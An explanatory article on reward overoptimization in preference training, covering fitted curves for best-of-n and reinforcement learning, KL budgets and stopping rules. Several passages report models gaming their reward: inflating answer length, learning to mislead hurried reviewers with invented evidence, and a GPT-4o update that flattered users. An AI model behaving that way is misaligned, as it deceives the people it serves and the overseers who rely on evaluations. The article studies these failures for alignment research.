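# Preference training when the best stopping point is unknown: which methods tolerate over-training, and how to choose when to stop

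## Why preference training has a peak that nobody can see

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward answers that people prefer. This stage follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. Because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, preference training relies on people choosing the better of two answers, which most people can do. It turns many such choices into a numerical score and then changes the model so that its answers score higher. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

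The score only approximates human judgement, which limits how far training can usefully go. Typically the answers improve at first, reach a peak, and then get worse while the score keeps rising. The people running the training can track the score but can't measure quality continuously or at low cost, so they have to choose a stopping point without knowing where the peak is. Stopping late harms the answers far more with some training methods than with others.

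### From pairs of answers to a reward

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt, an answer that a judge chose, and an answer that the judge rejected. To get from pairs to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each answer has a hidden strength r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

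P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every strength leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward has no natural zero.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers usually take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and adjust the weights to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. They commonly make one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The finished reward model scores any answer, including answers unlike any in the pairs.

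A reward model's output is a *proxy reward*, the score that training maximizes in place of human judgement. (A proxy can also be a hand-written rule.) The *gold reward* is the score that an experiment treats as true quality. Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimize against a proxy and measure the gold reward at every point, which is impossible in a real training run because it has no gold reward.

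### Reward minus a price for moving

Maximizing the proxy alone would let the model drift anywhere, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

average proxy reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference policy)

"Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model seen as a rule for producing answers. The *reference policy* is the model that preference training starts from, or that developers keep the trained model close to. It is usually the fine-tuned model from the previous stage. *KL divergence* measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. Developers estimate it by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging log π(answer) − log π_ref(answer), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference policy give to the answer. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Identical models have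 a divergence of zero, and the divergence is large when the trained model often produces answers that the reference policy would almost never give. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. For a given β, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales, so a small β lets the policy shift strongly toward answers that the proxy scores highly.

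Best-of-n sampling is one way to pursue a high proxy reward. Developers leave the model unchanged, draw n answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means stronger optimization, though the divergence grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n.

In online reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers, the proxy scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. Two common algorithms are PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt.

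Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on the fixed pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. A coefficient β again controls how strongly the preferences pull the model away from that policy.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's weights and trains a small low-rank addition to its weight matrices, which saves a lot of memory. It works with either kind of training.

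### How a useful score goes wrong

Goodhart's law is the observation, from the economist Charles Goodhart's work on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The agreement between a reward model's scores and human judgments is one such regularity. It may hold well on ordinary answers and still fail on answers that training has selected for their high scores. *Overoptimization* is the regime in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

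Random error in the proxy is not enough to cause the downturn. Gao and colleagues consider the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. Selecting answers with a high proxy reward then raises the expected gold reward by a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain (one half if noise and gold reward vary equally), so quality never turns down. They attribute the downturn mainly to the model moving, as optimization proceeds, to answers that the preference data did not cover, where the link between proxy and quality is weaker. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model learns to favor length without limit, even though longer answers stop being better at some point.

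A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the mechanism concrete. A model can give three answers to a prompt: a good one (quality 0.9, probability 49%), a middling one (0.6, 49%) and a rare bad one (0.4, 2%). The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. Now give the bad answer a spurious score of 1 and the other two a score of 0. The proxy rewards come to 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. On the two common answers the proxy ranks correctly, so a check on typical outputs would look fine. Applying the formula for the best policy at smaller and smaller β gives:

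| β | KL divergence (nats) | Good / middling / bad answers | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 49% / 49% / 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.09 | 0.38 | 79% / 11% / 10% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 75% / 2% / 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 14% / 0% / 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, the proxy rises because training replaces middling answers with good ones. Once few middling answers remain, almost the only way to raise the proxy further is to produce the bad answer more often, and the proxy column doesn't show this change.

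The same thing happens with answer length in real models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among chosen answers in preference datasets, which can lead reward models to score length as quality. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in proxy reward remained once length was held equal. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, 53% remained, so length explained less of the gain there.

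Answers can also become more persuasive without becoming more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model built from public chatbot comparisons. Human reviewers had three minutes per answer. Their approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers accepted 46.7% of answers before and 70.2% after. Reviewers described invented or cherry-picked evidence and arguments that were internally consistent but false.

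Reward models have since improved, but unevenly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, most of them near the state of the art. Several of the newer ones penalize long answers, apparently because their developers had curated the data against verbosity, and they sometimes score a concise wrong answer above a longer correct one. Correcting a known bias can therefore leave a reward model with a different one. All five also still scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they were hedged.

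A flawed proxy does not always produce a peak in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is off by a constant still ranks every answer correctly and does no harm; with other errors, quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Quality can also stay flat while the proxy score rises. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO and a LoRA adapter to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a hand-written reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while their score for correct answers hovered around zero. (A 256-token limit made the problem worse because longer answers ran out of room for a conclusion.) Still, with learned rewards, quality usually rises and then falls, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern as remarkably consistent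 across alignment methods and model sizes.

### Overfitting and loss of variety are different problems

A model overfits when it learns its particular training pairs instead of the pattern behind them. It ranks those pairs correctly but does worse on new pairs from the same judges. In overoptimization, the model may generalize well, earning a high proxy reward on prompts it has never seen, but the metric itself, in Lambert's words, "was never quite right." Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. The distinction still matters in practice because fresh pairs from the same judges will reveal overfitting but may not reveal overoptimization. The two may occur together, for instance when a reward model has overfitted its pairs and training then exploits its errors.

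Loss of variety, often called diversity collapse, means a model gives nearly the same answer each time someone asks the same question. This can happen even with a perfectly accurate reward. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that it follows from the standard objective. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, and the reference policy gives both equally often. The Bradley-Terry rewards differ by log 4. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies that difference by ten, so the odds become 4 to the tenth power, about a million to one, and the majority's answer appears 99.9999% of the time.

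Quality can rise while variety shrinks. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of stories written by Olmo 3, an open family of models, at successive stages of training. By the end, variety in meaning had fallen by 63%, yet a judging model rated the trained models' stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. In one line of models, most of the loss of variety across tasks came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Shrinking variety is a drawback, particularly for creative work, but it does not show that a run has passed its peak.

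### Why held-out loss does not mark the peak

The standard way to avoid over-training in supervised learning is to compute the loss on held-out data during training and stop when it starts to rise. This works because the held-out examples include the correct answers for the task that matters.

Preference training doesn't meet that condition. Held-out prompts are easy to get, but the only automatic score for the model's answers to them is the proxy reward, which has the same flaws there as on the training prompts. Held-out preference pairs contain human judgements, but of answers collected earlier, often from a different model, so they provide little information about the answers the trained model now gives. DPO has an ordinary held-out loss, but *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) found that it did not reliably predict later performance.

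One could instead score saved checkpoints directly on what one cares about. For supervised models, *Don't stop me now* (2026) found that this usually picks a checkpoint close to the best one. In preference training, people would have to judge new answers from every checkpoint, which is expensive. The experiment by Wen and colleagues also shows that hurried human judgement can be wrong in the same direction as the proxy.

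Even a well-resourced developer can miss a fall in quality. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The company's early assessment blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the episode is stronger evidence that evaluations can miss a problem than that the training run was too long.

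### What it means to fail gracefully

Developers who cannot see the peak will sometimes overshoot it, so they need to know how much true quality a method loses past the peak as well as its best possible result. A method *fails gracefully* if it loses little true quality even when optimization runs well past the peak. Three properties make graceful failure measurable.

The width of the plateau is the range of optimization over which the gold reward stays within a chosen tolerance of its maximum, say 5%. In the three-answer example, the plateau extends to roughly 0.8 nats, about twice the divergence at the peak. The steepness of the fall is the gold reward lost per unit of optimization beyond the plateau. In the example, it averages about 0.14 per nat between 0.8 and 3 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so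 measurements in nats can be compared fairly only within one method.

Reversibility is whether developers can undo the excess without retraining. With best-of-n, they can draw fewer answers. After a run that changed the weights, they need an earlier checkpoint or a way to move the weights partway back. Measuring width and steepness requires a gold reward, so researchers can do it in experiments but nobody can do it during a live run. Developers can arrange for reversibility before the run starts, but they still have to judge how far back to go.

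## How fast quality falls after the peak

The quality lost by training too long depends on the shape of the quality curve after its peak. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure that shape carefully, and they described it with two short formulas, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning. These formulas let us calculate what share of the improvement remains when training stops too early or too late.

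### The experiment

The setup followed InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF before ChatGPT. All the models came from the GPT-3 family, and the policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. Gao and colleagues labeled the answer with the higher gold reward as the preferred one in each of the 100,000 pairs, so the labels contained no random error. They trained the proxies on 90,000 pairs and kept the rest for validation. They shifted and rescaled the rewards so that the starting policy had an average gold reward of 0 and the gold rewards had a variance of 1.

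They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and PPO. They set the KL penalty to zero in all PPO runs except those that tested the penalty itself.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Suppose we rank every answer the reference policy might give by its proxy reward, and let u be the fraction of answers that score below a given one. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has the density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For the best of n answers, log u averages −1/n, so:

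KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This formula gives 3.6 nats for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, not the exact value many papers had assumed. The bound is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n draws. If a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

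### Two fitted curves

Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so its square root behaves like a distance. With a and b as positive constants that depend on the method and the reward model, the gold reward is:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently because log d grows much more slowly than d.

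Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the early part of each run and checked it against the later part. This is a weaker test because they had already seen all the data when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

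Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·e^(a/b − 1).

### What moves the peak

With larger proxy reward models, quality peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while holding the policy and the data fixed, and found that the constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of parameter count. In reinforcement learning, one value of *a* fit every proxy, and only *b* changed, falling as the proxy grew.

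The location of the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a modest change in b moves it a long way. As an illustration, if a/b is 2.5, the peak is at 20 nats. If a better reward model lowers b enough to raise a/b to 2.75, the peak moves to 33 nats, although the gold reward there is only 17% higher. A stopping point that worked with one reward model may therefore be far off with the next. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the highest gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons.

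Policy size had surprisingly little effect on over-optimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But both reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy did not seem to exploit the proxy's errors sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

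The most disputed result concerns the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues repeated the PPO runs with penalties of different strengths. A stronger penalty made the KL divergence level off sooner, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty. In this experiment the penalty acted like early stopping, and a developer could have reached the same quality by ending an unpenalized run at the same divergence.

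At the same KL divergence, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward, so anyone without access to the gold reward would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was helping.

The paper warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. In the comments on Leo Gao's online summary, the authors added that they trusted it less than their other findings. They had seen it again in other environments, but they also had some evidence that it did not appear with other hyperparameters. One reader argued that the equivalence must break down for a good enough proxy, because if the proxy nearly matches the gold reward, a method that earns more proxy reward per nat must also earn more gold reward per nat. The reply, offered as a guess, was that penalized runs need many more steps to reach the same divergence, and those extra steps may do some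 unusual damage.

The experiment therefore shows that a KL penalty can fail to improve the trade-off between quality and distance from the reference policy, but not that it always fails. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit slowed the drift from the reference policy and appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

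### The cost of stopping at the wrong time

Let x be d divided by its value at the peak, so that x = 1 at the peak itself. Substituting this into each formula and dividing by the peak gold reward makes a and b cancel, which leaves the share of the peak gain that the model keeps:

best-of-n: x(2 − x)

reinforcement learning: x(1 − log x)

The cancellation is convenient because developers don't know a or b. As long as the formula holds, overshooting the peak by a given percentage loses the same fraction of peak quality for every reward model.

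At twice the peak distance d, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning still keeps 61%. Best-of-n is not necessarily more dangerous in practice, though, because developers control n or the number of training steps rather than d, and d grows very differently with each.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root, d, therefore grew roughly in proportion to the steps, so x is about the number of steps taken divided by the number needed to reach the peak. In best-of-n, the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak is at n = 100, d is 1.90 there and 2.07 at n = 200. Doubling n from the peak therefore gives x = 1.09 and a loss of (x − 1)², or 0.8%.

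| Steps, or n, relative to the peak | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain kept | Best-of-n with its peak at n = 100: share kept |
|---|---|---|
| half | 85% | 99% |
| the same | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 89% | over 99% |
| 2 times | 61% | 99% |
| 3 times | −30% | 98% |
| 10 times | far below zero | 92% |

A negative share means the model is worse than before optimization began. In reinforcement learning, this happens after about 2.7 times the ideal number of steps. Best-of-n in this example would need more than five million answers per prompt to reach that point.

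With the 5% tolerance used earlier to define a plateau, reinforcement learning stays on its plateau from about 70% to 133% of the ideal number of steps, and best-of-n stays on its plateau from 23 to about 600 answers. Best-of-n loses quality far more slowly per unit of effort, even though its curve is steeper when plotted against d.

A developer who knows the best number of reinforcement learning steps only to within a factor of two should aim low, because training for twice that number loses 39% of the gain, while training for half of it loses 15%. If the error is more likely to be a fixed number of steps in either direction, stopping early is no safer than running long and may be worse. Running 50% too long loses 11% of the gain, compared with 15% for stopping 50% short.

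These figures for training steps apply only without a KL penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the divergence levels off, so further steps hardly change d.

### How far to trust the numbers

All of these percentages come from curves fitted to one synthetic setup, in which a single reward model stood in for people. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results on WebGPT, but they caution that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble human judges. The setup also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and leogao's summary describes that mismatch as plausibly most of the difficulty.

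The reinforcement learning formula is wrong near the starting point. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it implies that the first 1% of the steps deliver almost 6% of the peak gain. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new formula predicted the later part of the runs substantially worse. The original formula is therefore more useful around and beyond the peak than for very short runs.

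Nats are comparable only within one method. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that, on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to move that far. Changes to a policy that are unrelated to the reward can add divergence without affecting quality, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour considerably. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward.

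The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold reward for a single prompt can change erratically. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the policy's best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55, the highest of all. A developer who checks only a handful of prompts could easily miss the peak or see one that isn't there.

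Large falls after the peak also occur with newer models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories. The policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a judge model picked the better one, and the policy was trained on that choice with the DPO loss. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, supplied the gold ratings on an Elo scale. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size that reasoned before its verdict, the gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the conventional Elo scale, this gap means the peak model would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one.

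A judge of the same size that gave its verdict without reasoning was less accurate on a fixed set of test pairs, but the policy trained with it reached a higher peak of 961. Accuracy on existing answers therefore does not reliably predict how well a reward model holds up under optimization.

### Why random noise cannot explain the fall

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot cause the fall, as the previous section explained. It does make selection less effective, because the highest-scoring answers are partly the luckiest ones, an effect known as regressional Goodhart. If the gold reward and the noise both average zero, then:

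expected gold reward = proxy reward × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the gold reward and N is the variance of the noise. If the noise has three times the variance of the gold reward, an answer with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of only 0.5. That is disappointing, but an answer with a proxy reward of 4 still has an expected gold reward of 1, because the relationship is a straight line with a positive slope.

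If the error and the gold reward are correlated but jointly normal, the relationship between proxy and quality is still a straight line, so quality has no peak. A strong enough negative correlation makes the line slope downward, and quality then falls from the start. For quality to rise and then fall, its relationship to the proxy must differ between ordinary answers and extreme ones.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended the argument beyond normal distributions. It proved that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper bound and the error is independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that this probability falls more slowly, some policies have an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from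 the reference policy, yet their true quality is no higher.

The rewards from the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They therefore think the fall Gao and colleagues measured comes from errors that depend on true quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. The errors in the previous section's three-answer example also depend on true quality, because only the worst answer gets a spurious reward.

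Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the early slopes of the proxy and gold curves to regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of the downward bend, b, to the move to unfamiliar answers. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller b because they generalize better to them.

How much quality falls can vary even among very similar reward models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on data with a different share of labels flipped. They treated one as the gold reward and used the others as proxies for best-of-n. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly fell as n grew, much as the noise model predicts. When the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold reward clearly fell for nearly every proxy.

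If unfamiliar answers cause the fall, new labels on the trained model's own answers should delay it. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If developers split a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one, the final gold reward rises by b·d·log k, assuming that a and b stay the same and the distances add up. The improvement comes entirely from the b term, which bends the curve down, and refreshing the labels does not reduce regressional Goodhart.

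*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a similar experiment with a 52-billion-parameter model. Two runs used the same settings and number of comparisons, but in one run, two-thirds of the comparisons used answers from improved models, including models already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model from that run. Even a reward model trained on all of these data ranked fewer pairs correctly when the answers came from the RLHF-trained models (67%) than when they came from the original models (74%).

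## Setting an optimization budget before the run

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted show how much gold reward a run loses by missing the peak. But locating the peak requires the constants a and b, which nobody can estimate without a gold reward. A developer who wants to set a limit before training has to base it on something else, such as the amount of preference data, an assumption about how wrong the proxy can be, a trial run with an artificial judge, or a forecast from smaller runs. The limit is usually a KL budget, the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that the run may reach, but it can also be a number of training steps.

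### How far the preference data can take a model

A reward model trained on few comparisons should support less optimization than one trained on many. Aouad and colleagues use a simple model to derive the square-root-of-the-logarithm law mentioned earlier for the height of the peak, and that model also suggests a budget.

They imagine a very large pool of possible answers. The gold rewards of these answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer in the pool suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between answers and a KL budget of K nats. Whatever the training method, the average gain in gold reward over the reference policy is then at most:

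σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof has two parts, one for each term inside the minimum. The first part bounds the reward gain in terms of the policy's distance from the reference policy. The reference policy samples answers without using their rewards, so the reward of its answer is a random draw. A standard inequality from information theory implies that a policy at divergence K can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

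The second part limits what the data can achieve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the expected reward of the others stays at the average. Even a developer who interpreted the data perfectly and ignored the KL divergence could do no better than always pick the best of those 2pM answers. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N), which gives the second term. (The extra 1 covers the option of picking an answer that nobody compared.)

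Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the reference policy can't raise the bound, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget grow with log(pM). They also show that if the developer compares every pair within a group of about √(2M) answers, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound when the budget and the dataset are both large.

The bound levels off beyond this point but does not fall. The proof that the bound can be reached uses an ideal proxy, equal to the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The theory thus explains why further optimization stops helping, but it leaves out the errors in real reward models that make further optimization harmful.

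The table gives log(1 + 2pM), in nats, for several values of M and p:

| Comparisons (M) | p = 1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 9.9 | 5.3 |

Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 (log 10) more nats of divergence, unless pM is very small. With p = 0.01, going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain by 14%. In best-of-n, 2.3 more nats means drawing ten times as many answers, so n can grow in proportion to the data. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the same increase, from 7.6 to 9.9 nats, takes only about 14% more steps. Reinforcement learning also uses more nats than best-of-n for the same gain, so its peak may not be near the values in the table.

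The budget varies as much across the columns as down the rows, and nobody knows which column applies. The quantity p describes how much the suitable answers to different prompts overlap, and so how well preference data generalizes from one prompt to another. Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized measure and do not estimate it. With 100,000 comparisons, the budget could be 3 nats or 12, depending on p. A developer can use the law to adjust a budget that worked before, but not to set the first one.

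The experiments test part of this. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold rewards, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. They also tried an idealized form of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which reweights the sampled answers instead of training a policy.

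Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, a straight line in √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in peak height. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the labels for that proxy were noisy, log M fit slightly better than √(log M). The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

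These fits describe the height of the peak, but a budget depends on its location. The fits are not evidence that the location moves by 2.3 nats with each tenfold increase in data. The gold rewards also departed from the normal distribution that the theory assumes, and the experiments used neither human labels nor actual policy training.

### Stopping when the proxy could be misleading

Another approach is to assume a limit on how wrong the proxy can be and stop as soon as an error of that size could make further training harmful. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) gives a stopping rule based on this idea, with a proof.

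We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. For a model that answers a single prompt, this is the probability of each answer. The average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function acts as a direction in the space of frequencies. The proxy and the true reward are two such directions, and if the angle between them is zero, they rank all policies identically.

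Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the two rewards is below 90°, this movement also raises the true reward at first. But frequencies can't fall below zero, so the policy eventually reaches a boundary and has to turn and move along it. Let α be the angle between the policy's current direction and the proxy's direction, and let θ be the largest angle that the developer believes possible between the proxy and the true reward. Once α + θ exceeds 90°, at least one reward function that the developer considers possible is falling. In measurable terms, the rule is to stop before the first step for which:

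gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × (the same ratio for unobstructed movement)

A developer who believes the angle is at most 10° can continue training until the proxy gain per unit of movement falls to 17% of its unobstructed value. At 30° the threshold is 50%, and at 60° it is 87%. If returns diminish as training proceeds, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst-case true reward than the threshold.

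Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C to a prompt a third of the time each, and their proxy scores are 1, 0.6 and 0. Moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest shifts probability from C, mostly to A. When C reaches zero, A is at 62.5% and B at 37.5%. The only way to raise the proxy further is to replace B with A, which raises it only 40% as much per unit of movement as before. Because sin 23° is about 0.4, a developer who thinks the angle could be larger than 23° stops here.

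Stopping is right if people actually rate B at 1 and A at 0.6, which makes the angle 47°. In that case, true quality has risen from 0.53 to 0.75, and further training would lower it to 0.6. If the proxy was correct, stopping leaves quality at 0.85 when it could have reached 1, so the developer misses about a third of the possible gain.

Karwowski and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments on 30,400 test cases in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of world. The median loss was about 0.1% in worlds with random transitions and more than 40% in grids bordered by a cliff. These results assume that the developer knows the angle. If the true angle is larger than the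 developer's limit, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

Readers debated the rule in the comments on the blog post introducing *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. One guessed that it would "stop so early as to be useless," giving the example of an agent that plays a Mario game and earns proxy reward for moving right. Once the agent has learned a little about moving right, it falls into pits more often than an agent that presses buttons at random. If falling into pits might be the true goal, the rule would have to stop training before the agent learned to jump over the first pit. Another reader replied that a limit on the angle rules out rewards so opposed to the proxy. This answers the example, but the rule then depends entirely on the limit. When asked how to find one, the second reader knew of some ideas but was not yet convinced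 by any of them.

John Wentworth raised a more basic objection, that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. The proxy typically fails because it stops resembling the goal at all in some new situation. For example, when British authorities offered a bounty for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes. One of the paper's authors conceded that the angle gives every situation equal weight, however rare. Two rewards can therefore seem close in ordinary use and still be far apart by this measure.

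In the earlier example with good, middling and bad answers, the proxy and true quality are 104° apart when the three answers are weighted equally, so a developer who knew the angle and followed the theory would not train at all. Yet KL-penalized training improved quality at first, because the bad answer started out rare and language-model training changes the probabilities of rare answers slowly. This is because it multiplies probabilities, whereas the theory assumes that training moves directly through the space of answer frequencies.

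The rule is more useful as a signal to collect data than as a signal to end the run. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the developer, on reaching the stopping point, collects better information about the true reward. This information improves the proxy and narrows the angle between it and the true reward, and training continues until the rule applies again. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward if the information keeps improving until the angle shrinks to zero.

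### Rehearsing with an artificial judge

Neither theory gives a usable number of nats. A developer can get one by running the whole process in advance with a strong reward model in place of the human judges, using that model's score as the gold reward, and seeing where the score peaks. Gao and colleagues designed this synthetic setup for research, but it can serve as a trial run with few changes.

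The developer first does a trial run with the reference policy, prompts, proxy reward model size and training method planned for the real run. A strong model labels as many pairs in the trial as people will label in the real run. It then scores the saved checkpoints, and the KL divergence at which this gold reward peaks becomes the budget.

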